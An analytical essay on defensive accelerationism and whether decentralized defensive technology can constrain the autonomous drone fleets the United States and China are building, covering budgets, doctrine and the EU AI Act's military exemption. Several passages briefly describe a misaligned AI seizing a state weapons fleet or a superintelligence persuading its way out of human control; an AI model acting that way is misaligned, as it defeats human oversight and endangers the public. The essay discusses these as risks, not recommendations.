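# Can decentralized defensive technology limit the autonomous weapons that states build for themselves?

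## What defensive accelerationism proposes, and against whom

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a programme for choosing which technologies to speed up. Its supporters want more money and talent to go into technologies that protect people and spread power, and less into those that favour attack or concentrate power. The founding text is *My techno-optimism*, an essay that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published on 27 November 2023. Buterin recommends tools such as air filters, vaccines, cryptography, local solar power and systems for checking doubtful claims online.

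Tools like these protect people from an attacker or an accident. Armed drones and robots raise a different problem when a government openly buys them for its own forces, as the United States and China now do. Knowing where d/acc came from and what threats its author had in mind helps show how far it can apply to such weapons.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered technologies that promise large profits and need no rare materials or big factories. He thought a watertight ban on such a technology was close to impossible in a world of many independent powers, and a single breach could be fatal if the technology were something like a self-replicating nanomachine. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive, and sometimes in what order. He therefore proposed holding back dangerous technologies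 and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others, a policy he called differential technological development. In biology, that meant speeding up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom wrote that a development that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security unless it comes from "countries we identify as responsible", in which case it is welcome because it widens their lead over potential enemies. He did not explain how to judge which countries are responsible, or discuss what happens when one stops being so. He also listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, found that fascinating because so many people see surveillance as a tool of tyranny.

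Twenty years after Bostrom, five researchers, most of them at Oxford, reworked the idea for people who fund and regulate research. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, took low-emission energy as their model, a case in which pushing one set of technologies ahead of another reduced a known harm. In a short summary, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept* (2022), they distinguish four kinds of technology:

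- Risk-increasing technologies do gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe.
- Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less dangerous.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the risky technology as it is.
- Substitute technologies bring similar benefits at less risk.

For a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, better containment would be a safety technology and a vaccine would be a defensive one. The difference matters politically because only someone with access to the laboratory can improve its containment, whereas outsiders can develop the vaccine without the laboratory's permission. All of this depends on foresight, and Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that people can sometimes anticipate what a technology will do and can sometimes change when it arrives.

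### Buterin's answer to the accelerationists

Buterin took up the idea during a dispute about technology. Six weeks before his essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) declared in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that more technology can solve any material problem. He described markets and innovation as a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward without end, and held people who slow AI down responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. In his only paragraph on international relations, which Drezner quotes in *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, Andreessen wrote that America and its allies should be strong and that military strength comes from technological strength.

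Buterin agrees with much of the manifesto. He thinks the benefits of technology are so large that even a ten-year delay would do great harm. He disagrees about what sets the direction of technology. In his account, the ozone layer is recovering because governments acted through the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because decades of worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. The pursuit of profit alone would not have led to those goals.

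The other half of the programme, spreading power, comes from Buterin's dislike of rescue plans that hand control to a few people. Days before the essay appeared, the board of OpenAI had tried and failed to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Buterin took the episode as a warning about five unaccountable people acting on secret information. He had also run nine social media polls asking whether people would rather see highly advanced AI delayed by a decade or monopolised by a single body with a decade's head start. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, pointed out that Buterin's followers tend to like decentralised alternatives to state currency, so they were likely to vote against a monopoly.

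The offence-defence balance connects protection with decentralized power. It compares how hard it is to attack successfully with how hard it is to defend successfully, at equal effort. Where defence is easy, a small community can survive without a strong protector. Buterin's favourite example is Switzerland, which leaves a great deal of power to its cantons and has mountains that discourage invaders. His opposite example is the Eurasian steppe, open country where people had to conquer or submit. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he writes that hard defence usually leads to a period of war of all against all, and eventually to rule by the strongest.

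A couple of hand-picked geographic examples don't establish a general rule about politics, and Buterin himself gives Swiss political strategy part of the credit. His more everyday argument, that good protection removes some of the excuses for coercion, is more persuasive. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers if computers are secure, and less reason to go after people who spread disease if vaccines arrive quickly.

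### Four families of tools

Buterin divides defensive technology between a world of atoms and a world of bits, and then divides the world of atoms by size. Among large-scale physical defences, he considers resilient infrastructure the most underrated and ranks it above "iron domes", missile defences named after the Israeli system that shoots down rockets. His example of resilient infrastructure is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion with little equipment on the ground.

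The ranking rests on a claim about casualties. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, Buterin argues, so local sources of power, food and medicine could save more people than interceptors would. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that runs a long-form podcast, he wished for a Starlink of electricity, by which he meant independent solar power for every home and village. He also likes the fact that such things are of little use to an attacker. (Starlink itself fits only half of the programme, since a single company, SpaceX, controls it.)

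Small physical threats are mostly diseases. In the interview Buterin imagined a plague that kills 45 per cent of the people it infects, with each case infecting 18 others. He reckoned that if buildings had filters or ultraviolet lamps that removed a typical virus particle from a room in about a minute instead of an hour, each case might infect only nine others or even fewer, even if nobody changed their behaviour. These were guesses in conversation, and an epidemic in which each case infects nine others is still explosive. Filters would only slow the spread to allow time for the rest of his scheme, which includes watching wastewater for early signs of an outbreak and making vaccines within days.

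Size tells us little about digital defences, so Buterin sorts them by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. He uses the term cyber defence for cases where agreement is easy. Hardly anyone disputes, for example, that a hacker who breaks into a stranger's digital wallet is in the wrong. One of his preferred tools is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A passport holder could use one to show a website that she is a real and unique citizen of some country without revealing which citizen she is. The site can then keep out floods of fake accounts while its users keep their names private.

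Buterin uses the term "information defence" for cases where agreement is hard, which include scams, faked images and misinformation. He told 80,000 Hours that a committed Bitcoin supporter would happily call Ethereum a scam and him a scammer. Anyone who builds a fixed list of liars into a tool therefore gains power over everyone who uses it. He prefers Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections or context to other people's posts. Its algorithm favours notes that people from across the political spectrum approve, so popularity alone does not get a note displayed. This kind of defence needs a large and varied group of people, whereas software can check a digital signature by itself.

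Buterin does not ask who the attacker is in his categories of physical defense. The question is unnecessary for a virus, but the answer is much less clear for an army. One citizen may see armed drones as protection while a neighbour sees the same drones as a threat, and both may change their minds after an election.

### Unease about weapons

Buterin is openly ambivalent about military technology. He found it easy to see the good in the weapons the United States was making in 2023, which Ukraine immediately used to defend itself. But he wrote in *My techno-optimism* that general enthusiasm for such weapons seems to require believing that the dominant technological power will reliably be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future. He asked whether an accelerationist has to bet everything on the present and future morals of the American government.

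Buterin went further in the interview, warning against concluding from Ukraine's success that better weapons of the same kind would make every island impossible to attack. Ukraine, with almost no navy, had cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. But people enter the field because of Ukraine, he said, and a year later something completely different is happening in Gaza. He was very sceptical of picking one player and trusting it to remain both good and dominant. Here he disagrees with Bostrom, whose qualification about responsible countries depends on such a choice, and with Andreessen's paragraph on American strength.

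People also disagree about what counts as defence. Nielsen gives the example of the shield against long-range missiles that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s. Although the shield looks purely defensive, many analysts argued that the United States would be more likely to strike first if it were safe from retaliation, and that the Soviet Union might do something rash as a result. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side, though Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly defensive on balance.

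Buterin accepts that some technologies are both offensive and defensive, but he regards them as ambiguous cases at the edges of a sound principle. I think few readers would disagree with him about air filters and village solar panels. The hard cases are mostly military hardware. He ranks resilient infrastructure above it, so most of his programme avoids those cases, but it also offers little guidance on weapons.

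### The fleet that a government orders

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This definition follows the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, whose January 2023 wording appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It includes weapons that an operator can override, if they can attack without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

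The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not firm. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius drones made by the American arms company Anduril. They can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to strike. Design and operating procedure keep the Altius semi-autonomous, and a government could later relax the procedure without buying new aircraft. It therefore makes sense to consider a state fleet as a whole, meaning all the drones, robots and command software that a government buys for its own forces, whatever their degree of autonomy today.

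A state fleet can become a danger in three ways:

- Its lawful commanders may misuse it, against another country or against their own citizens.
- A small group without lawful authority may seize it.
- A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, may come to control it.

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin raises three worries about AI. The one most directly about weapons is that robot soldiers would not refuse orders. Human soldiers and officials can, and he credits such people with preventing nuclear wars and saving lives during the Holocaust. With a robot army, he warns, a drunk and angry dictator could launch an invasion within hours. Nielsen admitted that he had largely missed the point that starting a war has always required some political consent. Buterin also fears, more broadly, that AI surveillance could let 500 people, or even five,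 control an entire country, and that a superintelligent machine could talk its way out of human control about as easily as an adult could persuade an eight-year-old. By 2025, he had come to see militaries as the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

People under threat generally want the tools in d/acc's four families, even if nobody has yet arranged to pay for them. Nielsen complained that Buterin never explained how to make safety more profitable, although markets have long supplied too little of it. By contrast, a government wants its autonomous weapons fleet, taxpayers fund it, and many citizens regard it as their own defence. This raises the question of what people outside a government can do about capacity that the government buys on purpose.

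## What the United States and China are building, and the military case for it

The United States and China both want cheap armed drones in very large numbers, and neither yet has a fleet that matches its announcements. American plans are easier to follow because Congress debates their funding in public. Most of what outsiders know about Chinese systems comes from parades, state television, company videos and old procurement notices. For both countries, it helps to distinguish between systems already in use, systems that have only been tested, and systems that leaders have only promised.

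### Replicator's missed deadline

On 28 August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. The systems were to be attritable, meaning cheap enough that a force can accept losing them in use. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said they would help overcome China's advantage in mass, by which she meant "more ships, more missiles, more forces".

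According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, officials hoped to spread American combat power over many inexpensive machines instead of a few costly ships and aircraft. An enemy would struggle to find and destroy them all, and might have to fire an expensive interceptor at each cheap target. The Pentagon never published a full list of the systems it chose, but it confirmed the Switchblade 600, a flying munition that circles while its operator looks for a target, and several small aircraft, including Anduril's Altius-600. It also picked seven companies to write software for autonomy and command.

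By the deadline the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems, according to a former defence official cited by the Congressional Research Service. *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, a commentary in the trade publication Defense One, gives several reasons. The chosen drones had persistent technical faults, fitted poorly with existing command systems, and cost too much to build in the numbers required. Some products were unfinished or existed only as concepts. The Pentagon also failed to obtain software that could direct a large swarm of different drones.

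Funding problems made all this worse. Replicator had no budget line of its own, so officials kept moving funds from other programmes, while members of Congress complained that they could not find out what they were paying for. The commentary gives no failure rates, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall came from faulty machines and how much from slow purchasing. The most serious gap was probably the missing swarm software. Without it, flying a thousand drones at once takes close to a thousand pilots, which removes much of the advantage of cheap hardware.

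### A request for $54.6 billion

In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said that December that Replicator was still "very much alive", according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’: Biden-era Replicator drone initiative lives on as DAWG*. The new group concentrates on larger attack drones, which can cover the distances of the Pacific. A separate programme, Drone Dominance, buys small drones for infantry units.

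DAWG received $225.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year. For 2027, the administration asked for up to $54.6 billion, DefenseScoop reported, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request would cover all uncrewed efforts, including training and upkeep, and would consolidate their oversight for the first time. The comparison therefore overstates the growth somewhat, since some of that spending would presumably have appeared elsewhere in an ordinary budget.

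Only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary budget. The administration put the remaining $53.6 billion in a proposed reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. According to Defense One, the appeal is that the group would have up to five years to commit the money, so it would not have to rush into buying hardware that might soon be obsolete.

As of mid-November 2026, Congress had granted none of the $53.6 billion. The House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill with $1 billion for DAWG. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* sets out a Senate draft with an additional $3 billion, part of $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. Even if the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary request, DAWG would receive about 7 per cent of what the administration wanted.

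The reconciliation bill looks unlikely to make up the difference. President Trump renewed his call for a $350 billion defence package on 12 November, but Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, wrote that it was unclear whether enough Republicans would vote for it. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, also thought after the midterm elections that reconciliation was probably no longer an option.

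The senators object mostly to the method of funding. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they complain that one-off sums do little to persuade companies to invest in new production. They add that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the government had committed only half of that law's defence money. The Pentagon has other possible sources of funds. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reported in June that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect spending on cheap drones.

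So the $54.6 billion is an ambition, and the fleet it would pay for is still a long way off. But even the $1 billion in the ordinary budget request would more than quadruple the group's budget in a year, so the government could fall far short of its plans and still buy a great many weapons.

### A command of its own

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he promised it "service-like authorities" in his speech. American combatant commands normally direct forces that the Army, Navy and other services have equipped and trained. Hegseth wants this one to combine buying weapons with fighting, so that soldiers, engineers and companies can change a weapon quickly after seeing how it performs.

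A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November by the team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. West and Strasiser plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operating by 1 October. Congress must authorise the command by law, but they wrote that if it does not act, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has.

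The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed something similar in June, when it included permission for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command in its annual defence policy bill. A committee staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that the proposal followed years of debate about how to centralise drone operations. Congress had not passed the bill by early September, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), so the command is still only planned, though it has an office and a deadline.

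The military has a practical reason to centralise. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who runs DAWG, visited a special forces group in Alabama that was exercising with six to eight drone systems, each requiring different skills. He said in Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026) that he wants to pick one or two and standardise them. Shared controls would simplify training and let fewer people direct more machines. They would also let anyone who gained control of the shared system reach more machines, a risk that matters little when every unit flies something different.

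### How autonomous the American weapons are

The United States has moved beyond prototypes with small attack drones. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2026, Travis Metz, the manager of the Drone Dominance program, promised orders for 30,000 of them within days (*To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). His team had invited 25 companies to a two-week contest at Fort Benning in Georgia, where about 100 service members flew the drones at targets up to 10 kilometres away and then rated the drones on whether they would take them to war.

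At $5,000 each, the 30,000 drones would cost about $150 million. Metz planned to buy another 50,000 or 60,000 in a second round beginning in August, and the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, expected 300,000 by 2027. Most of the early deliveries were for training.

People fly these drones. Metz told the senators that operators are "on the loop" all the time, a phrase that usually means a person supervises the weapon and can step in. Some entrants at Fort Benning used automated target recognition for the last 100 metres. If a pilot has already chosen the target and the software only follows it to the end, the drone is still semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

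Jamming is the main pressure to make drones more autonomous. A drone that depends on radio is useless once the enemy blocks its signal. Operators can change frequency, but the enemy can learn to block the new one too. They can also control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which avoids jamming but tethers the aircraft, or let onboard software finish the mission. Metz said the second round would test drones with satellite navigation and communications jammed, and that companies could choose their own solutions. West, then an adviser to the programme, wanted to "plow in autonomy" by the second or third contest. A company trying to win could therefore automate more of the flying even though nobody in the Pentagon had specified an autonomous weapon.

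The first American one-way attack drone used in combat was LUCAS, a larger aircraft that Wicker described as a reverse-engineered Iranian Shahed-136. American forces fired it at Iran a few days before the hearing. Shahed-type drones normally fly to coordinates that people set before launch, as a slow cruise missile does, and do not search for targets by themselves. That may change for LUCAS. Defense One reports that the Pentagon has chosen Shield AI to add its Hivemind piloting software to the drone.

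The public knows very little about DAWG's own weapons. Wicker said the group would lead on larger attack drones and small uncrewed boats. Marks refused to describe particular programmes because all of DAWG's systems are classified. DAWG is the office with the largest ambitions, but this secrecy makes its weapons the hardest for outsiders to place between remote control and full autonomy.

### What China has shown

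The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in October 2022 that China would speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Chinese strategists write about "intelligentised" war, in which AI connects sensors, commanders and uncrewed weapons so that a force can decide and strike faster than its enemy. These statements don't show how many such weapons China has or how well they work.

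Procurement records provide firmer evidence, though it is old. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searched more than 66,000 Chinese military purchasing notices from 2020 and found 343 contracts related to AI, the largest group of which was for intelligent and autonomous vehicles. It estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The records exclude secret contracts, and they show what the military sought to buy, which may differ a good deal from what it received.

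China has tested drone swarms for almost a decade. In 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together, and in 2020 it released footage of a truck firing small attack drones from a bank of 48 tubes. Videos like these show that the drones can launch quickly and keep formation, but not whether a swarm could find real targets under heavy jamming, which is much harder. The Jiutian, a large jet drone built to release smaller drones in flight, first flew in December 2025.

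Some larger aircraft are further along. The GJ-11, a stealth attack drone shaped like a flying wing, appears to be in service, and in November 2025 the Chinese air force released film of one flying beside a crewed J-20 fighter. At a parade in Beijing two months earlier, the military showed several newer jet drones that seem meant to accompany crewed fighters, along with very large uncrewed submarines and four-legged "robot wolves". In May 2024, Chinese soldiers brought a robot dog with a rifle on its back to an exercise in Cambodia, where a handler controlled it remotely. Observers at a parade can see that a machine has been built, but they cannot judge its software.

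The table sets the main systems side by side.

| System | Stage | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| US small attack drones | Entering units from March 2026 | Fly the drone and choose the target; software steers the last 100 metres in some models |
| US LUCAS | In combat since early 2026 | Set the target before launch |
| DAWG's larger drones and boats | Classified | Not public |
| Chinese GJ-11 | Apparently in service | Details not public |
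| Chinese swarms | Tested since 2017 | Role in choosing targets not public |
| Chinese drones to accompany fighters | On parade in September 2025 | Not public |
| Chinese armed robot dogs | In exercises | Steer by remote control |

Outsiders cannot confidently say that any system in the table selects and attacks targets by itself in regular service. States could be keeping such use secret, and the software on many of these machines is easier to change than the hardware.

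China's clearest advantage is in manufacturing. At the March hearing, Wicker said China had more than 90 per cent of the world market for small civilian drones, which he blamed on subsidies and predatory pricing. He said American models cost 5 to 25 times as much. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that China also dominates components such as motors and batteries. China could therefore probably build simple, remotely piloted weapons in enormous numbers during a war. How its more autonomous systems would perform is far less certain, because its forces have not fought a major war since 1979.

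### Why commanders want the fleet

The military case begins with Taiwan. In its annual report on Chinese military power, published in December 2025, the Pentagon judged that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over the island by the end of 2027. This judgement about capability does not mean that Beijing has decided to invade, and it comes from a department with an interest in larger budgets. But American commanders have to plan for a possible war thousands of kilometres from home and close to China's bases.

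Paparo's plan is to make crossing the Taiwan Strait too dangerous. In June 2024 he told the *Washington Post* that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would hold up an invasion for a month while other forces came to help. An invading army would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of open water in ships that are large, slow and hard to hide. Its opponents would only need to deny China control of the sea and sky, not gain control themselves, and Paparo argues in the Breaking Defense article that cheap drones now make denying control easier. China's leaders might not order an invasion if they expected to lose the fleet during the crossing.

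This is close to Buterin's own reasoning about Switzerland. If drones favour whoever is defending territory, a fleet of them could protect a small democracy from a far larger neighbour. A supporter of d/acc would find this argument much harder to dismiss than a general appeal to American strength.

The second attraction is that drones can attack far more expensive targets. Marks complained in September that an adversary can attack a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone, which puts the United States on "the losing end of that cost imposition curve". If only one drone in a hundred got through, each hit would cost the attacker $10 million, or 0.5% of the ship's price, although a single small warhead would rarely sink a warship. Attritable drones, built cheaply enough to lose, would let American forces threaten an opponent's expensive ships in the same way.

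But the savings depend on who builds more cheaply. West told the Senate that the United States had been paying $30,000 or $40,000 for the kind of small drone that its adversaries buy for about $500. Metz hopes to get the price below $2,000 by the end of his programme. Even at that price, trading small drones for small drones would favour China. The American cost argument is strongest when the targets are ships, which an invader needs and cannot quickly replace.

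Commanders also want to keep their soldiers alive. Reed told the hearing that drones now cause more than half of battlefield casualties in Ukraine and that Iranian drones had caused American casualties that same week. Michael described the front lines in Ukraine as "robot-on-robot now". A government that can send a machine into such fighting has a serious moral reason to send it instead of a soldier, even if the machine has no effect on deterrence.

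Finally, no military wants to be the only one to stop building these weapons. The main example in *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (Marks, 2026), the general's written testimony to the same hearing, is Rubicon, a Russian unit with its own funding, purchasing and training. Marks reports that Russian drones hunt artillery and supply hubs behind Ukrainian lines, and credits the specialised command with speeding up these attacks. If the United States gave up such forces while Russia and China kept theirs, its soldiers would still face the weapons but have less experience countering them.

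Rubicon is good evidence that a military should organise around drones. It is weaker evidence for letting machines choose targets, since Marks attributes Rubicon's advantage mainly to organisation. The fear of falling behind justifies matching what works on the battlefield, but it doesn't establish how much autonomy that requires.

### An unproven deterrent

Deterrence depends on what the other side believes, and China has reasons to doubt the American fleet. Chinese planners can read the same accounts of Replicator's faults and missing swarm software that Congress has read. Secrecy helps hide real capabilities from them, but it also makes it harder to convince them that those capabilities exist.

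The distances in the Pacific are a more specific problem. When a senator asked about the region, Metz conceded that the small drones he was testing do not suit many missions there. The Pentagon could meet its target of 300,000 and still add little to the defence of the strait unless it had placed the drones on or near Taiwan beforehand. Paparo's plan seems to need longer-range drones, which are DAWG's responsibility, and most of DAWG's funding still depends on the reconciliation proposal.

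Drones also become outdated quickly. Jeanne Shaheen, a Democratic senator, said that Ukrainians revise theirs every two weeks, whereas Drone Dominance holds a contest every six months. Metz replied that software changes much faster than airframes, and that companies may retrain their models weekly or even nightly. He expects units to use up their drones within months, mainly in training. A government that relies on such weapons for deterrence has to keep buying them for as long as the threat lasts. Each software change can also alter how a weapon behaves, making earlier tests a poorer guide to its behavior.

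Large numbers of autonomous weapons make mistakes harder to catch. Reed warned that many autonomous systems in one place would increase the chance of miscalculation. Metz, with 28 seconds left to speak, replied that the subject needed 28 hours. Defense One notes that nobody can approve each action when thousands of machines act at once, whatever the Pentagon's rules on human judgement require. A fleet deployed to prevent a war could start one through a faulty identification in a crowded strait.

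### Whether cheap machines make war easier to start

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. Leaders have a reason to hold back from war when they fear the public reaction to their own soldiers' deaths. Autonomous weapons can weaken that restraint by taking over many of the soldiers' jobs. A strong country attacking a weak one would then face less anger at home. Between roughly equal powers, they expect more small clashes, each of which might grow into a larger war. The argument doesn't depend on superhuman AI or malfunctions, and it is strongest if the weapons work as promised.

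One of the best reasons for the fleet is that it spares soldiers, but this is also a reason for concern, because it makes an unnecessary war easier to win support for. Nielsen's point about political consent, which he drew from Buterin's essay, relies on the same mechanism.

The objection assumes that fear of casualties restrains leaders and that nothing else would take its place. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Governments have fought long wars despite heavy casualties, and they would still risk defeat, economic damage or nuclear escalation even if no soldier went near the front. A cheap defence could also deter attacks by making them less likely to succeed. The overall effect probably depends on the opponent, because drones would reduce the political risk of an attack more when the target cannot hit back.

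The war with Iran is the most relevant recent case, but it is not conclusive. Reed told the hearing that American forces, operating alongside Israel, had carried out thousands of strikes within days, including hundreds with one-way attack drones. They evidently used conventional weapons for many of the strikes, and Americans suffered casualties when Iran retaliated. There is no sign that the availability of LUCAS influenced the decision to go to war. The campaign did show that a weapon's original justification does little to limit its use. Replicator began as a way to offset China's greater numbers in the Pacific, and Paparo defends its successor as protection against invasion, yet American forces first used one-way attack drones in combat to strike Iran.

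A government could reduce this problem by buying short-range drones and placing them where they can only defend a particular coast. Such a force might work well for Taiwan. The United States has to project power across an ocean, so it wants long-range drones, which are equally useful to an attacker. Marks told the Senate that DAWG works on "the offensive side of the house", while a separate task force handles defence against drones.

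## The argument that defensive tools do not reach a state's own fleet

The American government is asking for its fleet in public, and legislators are arguing over how to pay for it. Buterin chose his tools with other dangers in mind, mainly plagues, hackers and liars. The argument that they cannot limit such a fleet has four premises:

1. Defensive tools act on an attack, and an authorised purchase is not an attack.
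2. The state is both the buyer and the lawful user, so defenders have nothing to detect or block until someone uses the fleet.
3. Governments exempt their own forces from the safety rules that bind everyone else.
4. Governments have far more money and legal power than the people who build defensive tools.

If all of this is true, a government can keep building its fleet no matter how well d/acc succeeds elsewhere. A person can accept the argument and still want air filters in every school. Buterin himself has accepted much of it, but its claims about detection and money are too strong.

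### A purchase is not an attack

Most defensive tools work by blocking harmful events. A filter removes a virus from the air and a signature check rejects a forged message, whether or not anyone knows who caused the problem. In *d/acc*, Buterin complains that central authorities are often the source of risk, and mentions the possibility that Covid came from government-funded experiments on making viruses more dangerous. A filter would work just as well if that were true. People can therefore protect themselves from some government mistakes without waiting for the government to admit them.

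Defensive tools cannot block a state's weapons purchases, because buying weapons involves no hacking or infection for them to stop. When the Pentagon orders 30,000 drones, it pays a manufacturer with public money under a law that elected representatives passed.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also treat defensive acceleration as an answer to other dangers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development worldwide. They discuss defensive technology as a hope for a lightly regulated world where powerful AI spreads to many people, including terrorists. Threats of retaliation don't deter a suicide attacker, so defenders would have to block each kind of weapon. Barnett and Scher think this might reduce the harm from misuse and from AI systems that escape control. They list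 war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule as separate risks, and do not suggest that defensive technology would remove them.

Barnett and Scher are pessimistic even about the narrower hope, because defence would have to work in every relevant field and biological weapons look much easier to make than to stop. They favour a rival strategy, so they have some reason to judge this one harshly, but Buterin would probably accept their account of whom the tools are for.

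Defensive tools could still indirectly affect how many autonomous weapons a state buys. A country with local electricity generation, secure computers and good stocks of medicine is harder to coerce, so its government might decide that it needs fewer drones. It might equally decide to have both, as would probably be sensible for Taiwan. The effect is likely to be small for the United States, because the Pentagon wants long-range drones to fight across the Pacific, and solar panels at home do little to reduce that need.

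### Plenty to see, but nothing to block

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a fleet long before it goes into action. Congress publishes budget requests, and researchers found hundreds of AI contracts in Chinese purchasing notices. States keep many important details secret, as the United States does with its larger drones, but a big fleet is hard to hide altogether.

Outsiders have no defensive tool, in Buterin's sense, for acting on what they find. Software can shut out a hacker once defenders spot the intrusion, but someone who detects a lawful weapons contract can only complain, sue or vote.

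The Pentagon is also trying to make the law the only limit on how it uses the AI it buys. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. *Tech leader*, from the think tank R Street, quotes the memorandum's instruction to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. The memorandum also calls for models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Under such a contract, a supplier could not call a use of its model improper merely because its own terms forbid it. The use would have to be unlawful, and governments have a large say in what the law allows their forces to do.

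The premise fails when a small group or a misaligned AI system takes control of a fleet without lawful authority, because such a capture is clearly an attack. Defenders can look for stolen passwords, forged orders and altered software, possibly before any drones take off. But they would be searching the military's own networks, so civilians can help only if the military gives them access.

Misuse by a lawful commander is harder to defend against. Suppose an elected president orders drones to fire on protesters. The order carries a valid signature, so even a perfectly secure network would deliver it. Citizens would disagree about whether the president or the protesters were the attackers. Buterin's category of information defence is meant for such disputes, but it can only help people judge them and can't stop the order.

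### How governments exempt their own forces

Buterin doubts that regulation would cover what the tools cannot. In *d/acc*, he writes that any safety regulation a government passes would by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. The European Union, the Council of Europe and the United States all have a military exemption of this kind, whether as a clause or a practice, though for different reasons.

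The Council of the EU's text of the AI Act, the world's most detailed general law on AI, excludes systems insofar as people sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers a private company writing targeting software for an army as well as the army itself.

Under Article 5 of the Act, police need permission from a judge or an independent authority to identify faces on live cameras in public places. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop and delete the data. The Act requires no such permission for an army drone that picks a face out of a crowd, even if the drone then fires.

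The legislators had reasons for excluding military AI from the EU AI Act that do not depend on thinking it is safe. According to the Act's *Recital 24*, the exclusion follows from the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states, and from the fact that defence policy is subject to public international law. The laws of war bind armies and prohibit things that the Act never mentions, but they provide nothing like the Act's outside assessors and fines.

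The word "exclusively" also limits the exclusion. If an army lent its drones to the police, the Act could apply to the police use. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that other laws may narrow the exclusion further, and that national security is difficult to separate from public security in practice. This would matter most if a government used its fleet against its own citizens, because the operation would look a lot like policing. A court would probably not decide whether the Act applied until after the government had used the drones.

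The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, replaced two paragraphs of the article on the Act's scope and added another, but left the military exclusion unchanged.

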